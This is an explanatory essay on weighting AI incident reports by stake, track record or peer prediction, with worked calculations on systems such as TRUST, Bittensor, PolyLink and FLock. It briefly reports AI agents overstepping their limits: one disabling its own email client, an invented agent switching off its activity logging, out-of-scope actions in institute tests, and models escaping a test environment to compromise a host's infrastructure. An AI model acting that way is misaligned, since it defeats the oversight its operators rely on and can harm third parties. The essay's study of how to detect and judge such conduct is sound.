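# Weighting AI safety reports by wealth or stake, by track record, or by peer prediction

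## How reports of AI misbehaviour are weighed, and what "stake" and "track record" mean

The people responsible for an AI system often learn from reports that it has misbehaved, for example by deleting a company's code or sending malicious files to a stranger. A report here is any claim, by a person or an AI system, that an AI did or did not misbehave, including a score from a safety evaluation. Reports can conflict, so somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Stake weighting counts a report in proportion to the money its author owns or puts at risk. Track-record weighting counts it according to how often its author has been right before. Peer prediction pays for a report according to its statistical relation to other reports, so it can work when nobody can check the truth.

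Suppose a firm lets an AI agent maintain its servers, and one morning the agent's activity log has a forty-minute gap. An engineer at the firm reports that the agent switched the logging off. The agent's developer reports that a full disk stopped the logging service. The missing entries would have settled which report is right. A second AI system, which monitors the first, estimates a 70% chance that the agent disabled the logging deliberately. An outside researcher repeats the task twenty times and sees the agent disable logging in three of them, which proves only that it could have done so that morning. A fund that owns a lot of the developer's shares backs the disk explanation.

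The case is invented, but a similar one has happened. *Agents of Chaos*, eleven case studies in which researchers probed AI agents for weaknesses, describes an agent that disabled its own email client in a dispute over confidentiality because it had no tool for deleting emails. The researchers also saw agents pass libellous claims to one another, so a report doesn't deserve extra trust just because an AI system wrote it.

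### From intake to verdict

Someone files a report at intake. At triage, staff decide which reports to pursue and in what order. Investigators then collect logs, question the people involved and perhaps run the system again. Finally, someone reaches a verdict: the AI misbehaved, it did not, or nobody can tell.

An office can use reporters' weights at triage. If it receives 200 reports a month and can investigate 20, it chooses which ones to investigate based partly on each reporter's weight and partly on the harm at issue. Judges can also use weights at the verdict, when the investigation is inconclusive and they decide by adding up the reports. Each reporter *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, the weights sum to 1, and *x*ᵢ is 1 if that reporter says the AI misbehaved and 0 if not. The judges uphold the accusation when the sum of *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ exceeds one half.

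Giving a report too much weight at triage wastes a few hours of an investigator's time. Giving it too little is worse, because nobody investigates and so nobody discovers that the reporter was right. At the verdict, a wrong weight directly harms the accused or whoever the AI harms next. An office could therefore reasonably use reputation or a deposit to move a report up the queue but ignore both at the verdict.

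Proposals for public reporting systems tend not to specify how to weigh reports during triage. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary US reporting hub whose staff would follow up on "credible" reports, but it gave no rule for deciding which reports are credible. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the choices California faces as it implements its new AI law.

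### Two kinds of error, and the trouble with rare events

A verdict can go wrong by missing real misbehaviour or by accusing an AI that did nothing wrong. A single accuracy figure combines the two errors, which is especially misleading when misbehaviour is rare.

The UK's AI Security Institute produced one of the few real counts of AI misbehaviour. Scientific American reported that the institute found 19 actions outside the intended scope of its tests, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Of the 19 actions, 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the rate in everyday use is presumably far lower.

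Suppose anyway that the AI misbehaves in 8.2% of runs, and that a reporter is right 80% of the time whether or not the AI misbehaved. In 1,000 runs, the reporter flags 66 of the 82 in which the AI misbehaves and 184 of the 918 in which it behaves properly. Of those 250 accusations, 66 are true, or 26%. If the AI misbehaves in only one run in a thousand, less than half a percent of accusations are true. But people file reports because something looked wrong, not on randomly chosen runs, so misbehaviour should be more common among reported cases than among all cases, though nobody knows by how much.

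A reporter who always answered "no misbehaviour" would have been right on 92% of the institute's runs but would have caught none of the misbehaviour. Any scheme that rewards accuracy alone has to account for such reporters.

Missed misbehaviour is also the harder error to count. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that relies mostly on public reporting, warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

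Counting either error requires ground truth, which is a finding about what the AI did that doesn't depend on the reports being judged. This is often hard to get. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing incident reporting draws largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works) and its browser history. The developer or the user holds those records, and either may be a party to the dispute.

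Even a proper investigation may not produce one agreed account. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated from outside with OpenAI's cooperation. METR and OpenAI could not agree on how to describe some of the redacted material. METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone of its text in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI published a separate report that METR had not seen beforehand. None of this implies bad faith. But this is about the best access outside investigators currently get, and OpenAI, which had the most to lose, still held much of the evidence and commented on METR's draft.

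### Where reports go in 2026

No single office collects reports about AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that as of November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. New York and Illinois have since adopted such mandates (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state and creates a hotline for the public.

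The laws have gaps, and California's SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's July incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI did disclose it to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch consider it reportable under EU law but warn that future incidents may not be (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*). In November the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

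Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven design dimensions:

- its policy goal (learning from accidents, or holding someone accountable for them);
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- the type of incident (safety, rights or security);
- how far the risk has materialised, from a mere hazard through a near miss to actual harm;
- whether the law compels reporting;
- who may know the reporter's identity;
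- what the recipient does afterwards.

How reports should be weighted depends a good deal on whether the policy goal is to learn or to punish. An office that only wants to learn can look into doubtful reports, since nobody is fined because of them, but one that punishes needs weights it can defend to the accused. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that reporting systems rarely serve both goals, partly because the prospect of fines deters voluntary reporters. US aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its voluntary reporting system and guarantee anonymity.

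Anonymous reporters, however, cannot build up a track record, because nobody can tell which reports came from the same source. A lasting pseudonym would help, provided that reporters cannot pick a new one after a mistake.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of existing channels. It covers twelve reporting systems run by developers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), security bodies such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and public databases such as the AI Incident Database. Only three allow anonymous reports, while nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms range from 7 fields, for OpenAI's security bug bounty, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Recipients want more detail so that they can triage quickly, while reporters want shorter forms.

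Longpre and colleagues built a tool in response, also called FLARE-AI. It has six required fields, though reporters can fill in up to 30, and it turns one submission into a report that they can send to many recipients. When it was released in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

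Longpre and colleagues list some thirty kinds of information that a form might request, including severity, evidence, steps to reproduce the flaw and the reporter's connection to the system. The list does not include money at risk, tokens held or what happened to the reporter's earlier reports. A recipient, or the bug-bounty company running the form for it, may keep private notes on who has proved reliable, but it cannot weight reports by a reporter's money without asking about it. Decentralised networks that evaluate AI models use stake weighting. For incident reports it remains a proposal, and a search found only one example of it, in a vendor's tutorial, Chainscore Labs' *Setting Up a Blockchain-Based AI Incident Reporting System* (2026).

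### Exposure, bond and holdings

The word "stake" covers three different things, and an argument that works for one of them can fail for the others.

*Exposure* is what a reporter stands to lose or gain from the AI's conduct or from the verdict, so it has a direction as well as a size. In the logging case, the fund that owns the developer's shares loses money if the judges uphold the accusation, and a rival developer gains. The firm whose servers the agent maintains suffers if it keeps a dangerous agent or scraps a sound one, so it has a reason to want the truth. Adding the three exposures together would therefore not measure how strongly the reporters are motivated to be accurate.

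How believable a report is also depends on whether it serves the reporter's interest. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 21 of its entries from Anthropic's published assessments of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Both companies were reporting against their own interest, so their admissions are more convincing than denials would be, though this does not make their silence informative.

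A *bond* is money that a reporter forfeits if the judges reject the report. When software confiscates part of it automatically, this is usually called slashing. A bond discourages careless reports only if it is large compared with the reporter's exposure. Suppose the fund holds $10 million of the developer's shares and expects them to fall 5% if the judges uphold the accusation, which gives it an exposure of $500,000. If backing the disk story lowers the chance of that verdict by one percentage point, that is worth $5,000 to the fund, and a $1,000 bond will not deter it even if it is certain to lose the money.

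*Holdings* are the wealth or tokens a reporter owns, whether or not any of it is at risk. In token-weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the voter's tokens. A large holder may therefore decide a case despite having no bond on it and no exposure to it.

The Chainscore tutorial mixes these up within one design. It suggests that reporters lock up tokens, which they lose if their report is fraudulent, and that token holders stake tokens to vote on whether a report is valid. Elsewhere, it leaves the decision to a committee of approved members with one vote each. These are three different ways to decide who should be believed, and the tutorial does not choose between them.

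*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGIL, a system in which auditors check "skills", the packages of instructions and tools that AI agents load, before anyone can use them. Every auditor posts a bond and loses some of it for voting against the consensus, or for approving a skill that a later audit finds malicious. But Shen and colleagues weight votes by reputation alone, because if money counted too, a rich attacker could dominate the voting whatever their record.

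### Track records and how to score them

A track record compares a reporter's past reports with how the cases turned out. The difficulty lies in "turned out". In *TRUST* (2026), a design for decentralised auditing of AI, each human auditor has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which the system updates after every vote:

new *r* = 0.9 × old *r* + 0.1 × (1 if the vote was correct, 0 if not)

An auditor with a score of 0.50 moves to 0.55 after a "correct" vote or 0.45 after an incorrect one. A vote counts as correct if it agrees with the consensus, so the score measures agreement with other auditors. It reflects accuracy only to the extent that the consensus is accurate.

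A yes or no also doesn't show how sure the reporter was. Reporters can state probabilities instead, and the first thing to check is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated reporter gives a 70% probability of misbehaviour to a set of cases, about 70% of them turn out to be misbehaviour. Calibration is a fairly weak test, because someone who answered "8%" for every one of the AI Security Institute's 122 runs would have been almost perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the ten bad ones.

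A proper scoring rule scores probability statements so that speakers get the best expected score by stating their true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower Brier score is better.

In the logging case, the monitoring system reported a 70% probability that the agent had switched the logging off. Its score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if investigators find that the agent did so, and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the disk was full. If 70% is its real estimate, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. With the same estimate, reporting 100% would give an expected score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and reporting 50% would give 0.25. For any estimate *q* and reported probability *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

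Plausible-looking alternatives lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and *o*, a reporter who believed the probability was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the rule would reward overstatement.

### Five reporters

To compare the methods on the same case, suppose five reporters judge whether the agent disabled its logging. None has any exposure, and each is as accurate when the agent is guilty as when it is innocent.

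| Reporter | Share of the stake | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% of the time |
| B | 25% | 60% of the time |
| C | 5% | 90% of the time |
| D | 5% | 80% of the time |
| E | 5% | 80% of the time |

The reporters are also assumed to be independent, meaning that one reporter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption is optimistic, especially if several reporters are copies of the same AI model.

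If votes count in proportion to stake, the verdict is right 60% of the time. A holds more than half the stake, so the other four votes never change the verdict. In about 14% of cases, the verdict is wrong because A is wrong, even though B, C, D and E are all right.

If every vote counts the same, the verdict needs three correct reporters out of five. A and B are both wrong 16% of the time, and then C, D and E must all be right, which happens with probability 57.6%. Exactly one of A and B is right 48% of the time, and then at least two of the other three must be, with probability 92.8%. Both are right 36% of the time, and one more is enough, with probability 99.6%. Altogether:

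0.16 × 0.576 + 0.48 × 0.928 + 0.36 × 0.996 = 0.896

So an equal vote is right 89.6% of the time. That is much better than 60%, but slightly worse than C alone, which is right 90% of the time. Weights based on past accuracy can beat both.

If the stake-weighted system in this example scores reporters by how often they agree with the consensus, A's record is 100%, because A's report always decides the consensus. C, the best reporter of the five, agrees with A only when both are right or both are wrong. That happens 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58% of the time, so C's record looks barely better than a coin toss.

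Equal voting has its own serious weakness, the Sybil attack. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes this as creating multiple fake identities to undermine a network such as an online voting system. If A registers under four extra names, A casts five of the nine votes, and the accuracy of the "equal" vote falls from 89.6% back to 60%. A reporter with a bad track record can also escape it by registering under a new name. The paper suggests binding each AI agent to a legal identity that could be visible only to authorised parties, but no such scheme covers the people and AI systems that report incidents today.

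Under stake weighting, A gains nothing from the four extra names, because 60% of the tokens divided among five accounts is still 60%. The strongest argument for weighting by stake in a network that anyone can join is that names are much easier to invent than money is to get.

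## How stake-weighted evaluation of AI systems works

The first argument for stake weighting is that it resists Sybil attacks. If 1,000 honest auditors each lock up $500 for the right to vote on whether an AI misbehaved, an attacker needs more than $500,000 to outvote them, however many accounts the attacker uses.

This protection holds only if weight rises at least in proportion to stake. If a network counted the square root of each account's stake to help small holders, 100 tokens in one account would have a weight of 10, but the same tokens spread over 100 accounts would have a weight of 100, so a Sybil attack would work again. A network that can't tell who owns which account can therefore do little to reduce the advantage of the rich.

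Stake also gives reporters something to lose. The expected penalty for lying is the size of the bond times the chance of losing it, so a $1,000 bond with a 20% chance of detection deters only lies worth less than $200 to the reporter. This is a good reason to require a bond from everyone, but a weaker reason to give a $10,000 bond ten times the weight of a $1,000 one, since the person with $1,000 at risk may be more afraid of losing it.

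Finally, a staked network can operate without a central authority. *TRUST* argues that the companies that control access to AI models also set the safety standards and settle the disputes, and that a single auditor is an easy target for anyone who wants to attack or bias the result. Software can weight votes by account balance alone, so nobody has to check who the voters are. Even an anonymous reporter, who cannot build up a track record, can post money. This is most attractive when the accused runs the reporting channel. However, staked networks still tend to need some authority. *TRUST* requires credentials from its human experts, so somebody has to decide whose credentials count.

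### From a chain of reasoning to a verdict

The April 2026 version of *TRUST* shows how the pieces fit together. It audits the written reasoning of AI models and the logs of AI agents that work in teams. Software first breaks the reasoning into steps, from the overall goal down to single calculations. Programs check the calculations, language models check ordinary reasoning, and human experts judge strategy and the hardest steps. The designers expect the programs to make no errors, the language models to err 5% of the time and the humans 30%. Each vote that a step is sound or flawed is a report in the sense used here, and votes become a verdict as follows:

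1. A lottery picks a committee for each step. An auditor's chance of selection is proportional to the tokens that auditor has staked.
2. Each auditor seals a vote by publishing a hash, a string computed from the vote and a secret random number, which hides the vote. Once the deadline has passed, the auditors reveal their votes and numbers, and the software checks them against the hashes. Nobody can wait and copy the majority. An auditor who seals a vote and never reveals it forfeits the stake for that round.
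3. The software counts the votes in proportion to stake. A step passes if auditors with at least 66% of the committee's stake approve it.
4. Each human auditor's reputation *r* rises or falls by the rule given earlier.
5. Auditors who agreed with the consensus earn a reward. Those who disagreed lose a fixed penalty with probability *p*min + (*p*max − *p*min)(1 − *r*), so slashing hits auditors with a bad reputation more often.

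The whole chain of reasoning passes only if the approved steps make up a set share of the total and every step on the path from the goal to the answer has passed.

In the designers' worked example, the reward is 6, the penalty is 8, and the slashing probability runs from 0.2 for a perfect reputation to 0.5 for the worst. An honest human with the worst reputation expects to earn 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3.0 per step, while an auditor who always votes wrongly expects to lose 8 × 0.5 = 4.0. The designers noticed that 0.2 breaks a condition of their theorem and raised it to 0.35. They calculate that an honest auditor has less than one chance in 10⁸⁰ of a net loss over a day of 1,440 steps.

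### What the 72.4% measures

The October 2025 version of *TRUST* reports a headline accuracy of 72.4%, measured on 200 samples from a dataset of AI reasoning in which annotators had marked which steps and answers were right. This is how often the full system agreed with the annotations. A simple majority vote of language models agreed 68.7% of the time, and the best single model 67.7%. With 200 samples, each figure typically varies by about three points by chance, so the 3.7-point lead over majority voting is weak evidence that the full system is more accurate.

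The researchers then flipped up to 20% of the votes at random to imitate corrupt auditors. Accuracy fell to 63.4%, compared with 61.4% for majority voting. They describe this as graceful degradation, but the lead over majority voting shrank from 3.7 points to 2.0. Random flips are also milder than a real attack, in which corrupt auditors would choose which votes to change. The experiment didn't test 30%, the share of adversaries the design is supposed to tolerate.

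On a second set of 200 questions, the system scored only 34.1%. The best of the other voting schemes scored 30.5%, but one model on its own, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 60.9%. GPT-OSS-20B strongly favoured reasoning it had written itself, which is a good reason not to use it as the sole judge, but using the vote to remove this bias greatly reduced accuracy.

The best results come from a small study in which 15 doctoral students audited ten school mathematics problems alongside the software. The combined system reached an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would mean no missed errors and no false alarms, compared with 0.77 for humans working alone. The score dropped to 0.40 when the researchers cut the reasoning into arbitrary chunks instead of logical steps, so how the system divides the work seems to matter a great deal. It is hard to tell whether stake adds anything, because the main results do not compare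 the same auditors with and without stake weights.

The April version of *TRUST* adds a test closer to everyday misbehaviour, in which AI agents needed the network's approval before sensitive actions such as deleting files or transferring money. The rate of harmful actions fell from 8.2% to 0.4%, and the agents completed slightly more of their tasks. Again, this large improvement can't be credited to stake in particular, because any competent approval check would prevent some of the harm.

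### A committee of five

The paper also calculates how reliable a human committee should be. It assumes that the committee has five seats, 10% of seats are adversarial and always vote wrongly, honest auditors err 30% of the time, and a sound step needs four correct votes to pass. The paper reports that sound steps pass 84.7% of the time.

The paper's own formula gives less than half of that. A seat votes correctly if its holder is honest and makes no mistake, which has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The chance of at least four correct votes out of five is

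5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ = 0.291 + 0.099 = 0.391

So the committee rejects a sound step about 61% of the time. Even if three votes were enough, the figure would be only 73.3%. The same method gives the chance that a flawed step slips through, which requires four wrong votes:

| Adversarial seats | Sound step passes | Flawed step passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 39.1% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 17.5% | 20.0% |

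With 30% adversaries, the committee passes flawed steps more often than sound ones, because each seat's vote is then correct only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

With 10% adversaries, a seat is right 63% of the time, which is below the 66% required for a step to pass, so adding seats makes a sound step more likely to fail. The designers' proof that accuracy improves with committee size assumes a simple majority vote and no adversaries.

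*TRUST* can claim to tolerate 30% adversaries mostly because programs and language models, rather than humans, handle 90% to 95% of the steps. A committee of five language models that each err 5% of the time passes a sound step 97.7% of the time, but this calculation assumes that the models err independently and are never adversarial. That may be fine for ordinary arithmetic checks. It ignores much of the problem when the committee must judge whether an AI system misbehaved, because the auditors may be copies of that system or closely related models.

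If someone used the supermajority rule for incident reports, its errors would depend on what "pass" means. A committee like this one would dismiss 61% of true accusations if "pass" meant upholding the accusation, or find against the AI in 61% of the cases where it had behaved properly if "pass" meant clearing it. Either error rate is too high for a final verdict, although a committee that rarely passes a flawed step could be useful for triage.

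### Stake counted twice

All of these figures are for five equal seats, but in the actual design an auditor's stake determines both their chance of selection and the weight of their vote. An auditor with four times the stake of another sits on roughly four times as many committees and has four times the weight on each, so their expected influence is roughly sixteen times as great.

Suppose one holder has 20% of all the tokens and 80 others have 1% each. If the lottery fills five seats one at a time in proportion to stake, the large holder gets a seat on about 68% of the committees. On each of those, the other four members have 1% each, so the large holder has 20/24, or 83%, of the committee's stake. That is more than the 66% needed, so it decides about two thirds of the cases by itself, even though its share of the tokens is well within the 30% limit.

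If the same holder divided the tokens among twenty accounts of 1% each, it could force a flawed step through on fewer than 1% of committees. The design therefore removes the incentive to split tokens and also rewards merging them, so small holders who want influence have to pool their tokens behind one account. A simple fix would be to assign seats by a stake-weighted lottery in which large holders could win several seats, each with one vote. The designers mention caps on stake as a safeguard against concentration but do not include one in the formulas.

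### When the consensus is wrong

This design counts a vote as "correct" if it agrees with the consensus, so the payoffs reverse if dishonest auditors control the result. On committees that always reach the wrong answer, an honest auditor who is still right 70% of the time agrees with the consensus only 30% of the time and expects 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 8 × 0.5 = −1.0 per step at the highest slashing probability. A dishonest auditor earns the full 6. The honest auditor's reputation drifts towards 0.3 and the dishonest one's towards 1, so the system's records will mislead anyone who investigates later.

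The incentives can go wrong even without a takeover. An honest auditor's expected profit is 3.0 only if every correct vote earns the reward, which requires the consensus to always be right. But the committee of five described above rejects most sound steps. If the consensus is the recorded result, an auditor who correctly approves a sound step will often be outvoted and miss the reward.

An auditor who rejects every step without reading it can expect to earn more than an honest one. If the other four voters are each correct 63% of the time, the stakes are equal, and the slashing probability is 0.5, the auditor who rejects everything expects to earn 4.4 on sound steps and 5.8 on flawed steps. An honest auditor expects to earn 2.2 and 3.3, respectively.

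The October version of *TRUST* discusses lazy auditors who approve everything because 70% to 85% of reasoning steps are correct anyway. Its remedy is to plant steps with known errors and see who approves them. This wouldn't catch an auditor who rejects everything, which would require also planting steps known to be sound. In both cases, someone has to supply the correct answers independently of the vote. Even when the consensus is honest, rewarding agreement penalizes anyone who reports something rare.

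### A market that pays validators to agree

Unlike *TRUST*, which is a proposal with experiments, Bittensor is a working network with years of public records. In 2025 it was the largest decentralised AI project by market value. Participants called miners run AI models or do related work, and validators score the miners. The network is divided into separate markets called subnets, each with its own task, such as answering prompts or translating text. It pays everyone in a token called TAO. In the period with good data, 41% of each subnet's new tokens went to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner.

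Nobody can look up the true value of an AI's answer, so the network has to construct a verdict from the validators' scores. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes how. For each miner, the software finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, and it cuts any higher score down to that level. Suppose validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Only 25% of the stake supports a score above 0.3, while 60% supports at least 0.3, so the software clips the 0.9 to 0.3. The miner's total is then

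0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.26

Without clipping, it would have been 0.41. The rule is meant to deter a minority of validators from conspiring to overrate their own miners. It cuts the overrated miner's pay, and a penalty that each subnet can adjust also cuts the pay of the validators who overrated it.

Clipping lowers scores above the ceiling but does not raise low ones. If validators with 75% of the stake give a miner 0.3 and the remaining 25% give it 0, the ceiling stays at 0.3 and the miner's total falls from 0.3 to 0.225. The dissenters can therefore reduce the miner's score by a quarter but cannot remove the miner. That limit is welcome if they are sabotaging a rival, but it also applies if they alone noticed that the model leaks its users' passwords.

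Bittensor pays validators through "bonds", which are shares in a miner's success rather than deposits. A validator's bond to a miner is its stake times the score it gave, after any penalty, divided by the sum of that product across all validators. The software averages bonds over time, typically giving the newest value a weight of 10%, so a validator who discovers a good miner early profits for a while. The validator's reward is the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by that miner's share of the rewards. If two validators submit identical scores and one has ten times the stake, it earns ten times as much.

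Bittensor's developer documentation refers to "the most trusted validators (as measured by stake)", which assumes, without showing it, that stake measures trustworthiness. The network's security argument has the same premise. Bittensor's simulations assume that honest validators hold the majority of the stake, and test whether a dishonest minority can increase its share over time. Honest validators with 60% of the stake keep their share if honest miners supply at least 60% of the useful work and the scores on each side are uniform. If the scores vary by 40% of their average, the requirement rises to 73%, because manipulation is harder to distinguish from honest disagreement. An older whitepaper, *Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring* by Luus, Steeves and colleagues, describes a possible attack by a group with 40% of the stake that supplies 25% of the useful work. An honest majority is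 therefore necessary for the guarantee but not always sufficient.

### Who holds the stake, and what earns the rewards

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured what happened in practice using 6.66 million daily records from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025. The records cover 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets. Of these wallets, 106,839 had acted as miners and 37,642 as validators (a wallet can do both on different subnets). Both researchers work at FLock.io, which has its own decentralised AI network, but they used public data that others can check.

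In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. They held less than half in only three subnets. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one party owns everything, averaged 0.98. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held the 51% of stake needed to control the result, which can mean two or three wallets on a small subnet. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

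These figures somewhat exaggerate the concentration, because most wallets belong to miners, whose stake doesn't count in the scoring. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66% of the stake. A validator's stake also includes tokens that other people have delegated to it, so a big validator may represent many owners. But the validator submits the scores, and owners who dislike those scores can only move their tokens elsewhere.

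Lui and Sun then asked whether rewards followed stake or performance. They computed correlations on each subnet, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one:

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

For both groups, wealth predicted pay much better than performance did. The miners' figures in the last row matter most because they show that wealthier miners did not do noticeably better work by the network's own measure.

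That measure is not very good. A validator's "performance" is how closely its scores match the stake-weighted median, which large validators largely determine. The correlation of 0.45 to 0.65 between validators' stake and performance may therefore reflect their influence over the median rather than skill. A miner's "performance" likewise depends on how much validators agree about it. The study shows convincingly that rewards followed stake more closely than agreement, but nobody measured whether the scores were accurate.

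Lui and Sun recalculated past rewards under three rules that tied pay more closely to performance. A bonus of up to 20% for well-rated participants raised the correlation between miners' performance and reward by only 0.009. Making the division of rewards between miners and validators depend on performance raised it by 0.04. The strongest rule replaced a miner's usual ranking with its performance score, which raised the correlation by 0.36 and almost eliminated the link between stake and reward. Lui and Sun consider the loss of that link a serious drawback because the network relies on stake for its security. It might be a benefit in a reporting system that needs accurate scores from its members.

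They recommend capping each wallet's stake to guard against takeovers. The software would rank wallets by stake and ignore any stake a wallet holds above the 88th percentile. When they recalculated the data with this cap, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from between 1% and 2% to about 20% in daily, weekly and monthly snapshots. Gentler formulas, which counted a power or the logarithm of each wallet's stake, only doubled or tripled that share.

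This result is weaker than it looks because the study counts wallets, not people. A holder with 1,000 tokens who faces a cap of 10 can spread them over 100 wallets and keep the full weight. The power and logarithm formulas also give holders a reason to split their tokens, as explained at the start of this section. The recalculation kept every wallet as it was, so it could not show the effect of splitting. A cap would work if opening a wallet cost enough or if the network knew who owned each one, but knowing the owners would require some form of identity check, which stake was supposed to make unnecessary.

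The data stop the day before an upgrade that changed how Bittensor values its subnets, so the exact numbers apply only to the older network. The upgrade may have increased or reduced concentration.

### Two other ways to price disagreement

PolyLink runs language models on other people's computers and uses validators to check the quality of the answers. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested it on 20 devices in different places. It relies less on stake than the other designs do. Every eligible validator has the same chance of joining the committee, and the verdict is the plain median of the scores. A validator whose score differs from the median by more than a set threshold loses a fixed fraction of its stake. If five validators give 0.80, 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.20, and the threshold is 0.2, the last one loses stake, even if it was the only one to notice a hidden fault. Because a larger stake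 doesn't improve the chance of selection, a rich validator can gain seats by dividing its money among several accounts, each with the minimum deposit. The reward rule is also flawed, because validators receive a base share plus whatever the worker loses through a low score. With a reward of 100 and a base share of 20%, a worker with a score of 0.9 gets 72 and the validators get 28. At a score of 0.5, the worker gets 40 and the validators get 60. Validators can therefore all profit by agreeing to mark the worker down, although the risk of losing stake discourages any one of them from doing so alone.

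FLock, a network for training language models jointly, uses the stake-weighted average of validators' scores as its verdict on a model. *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula in which a validator's share of the reward is proportional to *e*^(−λΔ) × *s*^α, where Δ is the distance between its score and the verdict, *s* is its stake, and λ and α set how much distance and stake matter. Suppose one validator has 90% of the stake and scores a model at 0.2, while another has 10% and scores it at 0.8. The verdict is 0.26, which is 0.06 from the first validator's score and 0.54 from the second's. With λ = 5 and α = 1, the first validator receives 99% of the reward. Its stake alone would have earned it 90%, and the other nine points come from being close to a verdict that it mostly set. Setting α below 1 would reduce the advantage of large stakes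 in the payout, but it would leave the verdict at 0.26 and let validators earn more by splitting their stake among several accounts.

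## When wealth is a sign of accuracy and when it is not

Staked networks give large holders more influence, and resistance to Sybil attacks is a good reason to do so, but it isn't evidence that large holders are right. To argue that they are, designers usually appeal to "skin in the game", the idea that people with more to lose take more care. Economic models of this idea suggest that whether wealth is a sign of accuracy depends largely on how the holders got it. Purchased tokens are a poor guide to accuracy, while winnings from earlier bets on similar questions can be a very good one.

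### Averaging votes by holdings

Tsoukalas and Falk (2019), in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, modelled a platform whose token holders estimate an unknown quality, such as how reliable a news source is. It could equally be the severity of an AI incident. The model works like this:

1. All voters start with the same prior, a bell curve that describes what they believe before they see any evidence.
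2. Each voter receives a private signal, which is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent. Some voters have a larger error variance (average squared error) than others, and everyone knows everyone's variance.
3. Each voter submits a number, and the platform averages the numbers, weighting each by the voter's share of the tokens.
4. The tokens gain value as the average gets closer to the truth. Someone with 10% of the tokens gets 10% of the gain.

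A truthful voter reports their own best estimate and ignores the other voters. If the prior has mean *μ* and variance *σ*₀², and the voter's error variance is *σ*ᵢ², the best estimate after a signal *s* is *μ* + *β*(*s* − *μ*), where *β* = *σ*₀²/(*σ*₀² + *σ*ᵢ²). When the prior is diffuse (the voters know almost nothing in advance), *β* is close to 1 and truthful voters report approximately their signals.

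Suppose the prior is diffuse and three truthful voters hold 80%, 10% and 10% of the tokens. The large holder has an error variance of 4 and the small holders have 1 each. Because the errors are independent, the error variance of the average is the sum of each squared weight times that voter's variance. With token weights, this is

0.8² × 4 + 0.1² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 2.58

The best possible weights are proportional to precision, which is 1 divided by the variance.

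| Weighting | Weights | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| By tokens | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Best possible | 0.11, 0.44, 0.44 | 0.44 |

Token weighting does nearly four times as badly as equal weighting, and worse than relying on just one of the small holders.

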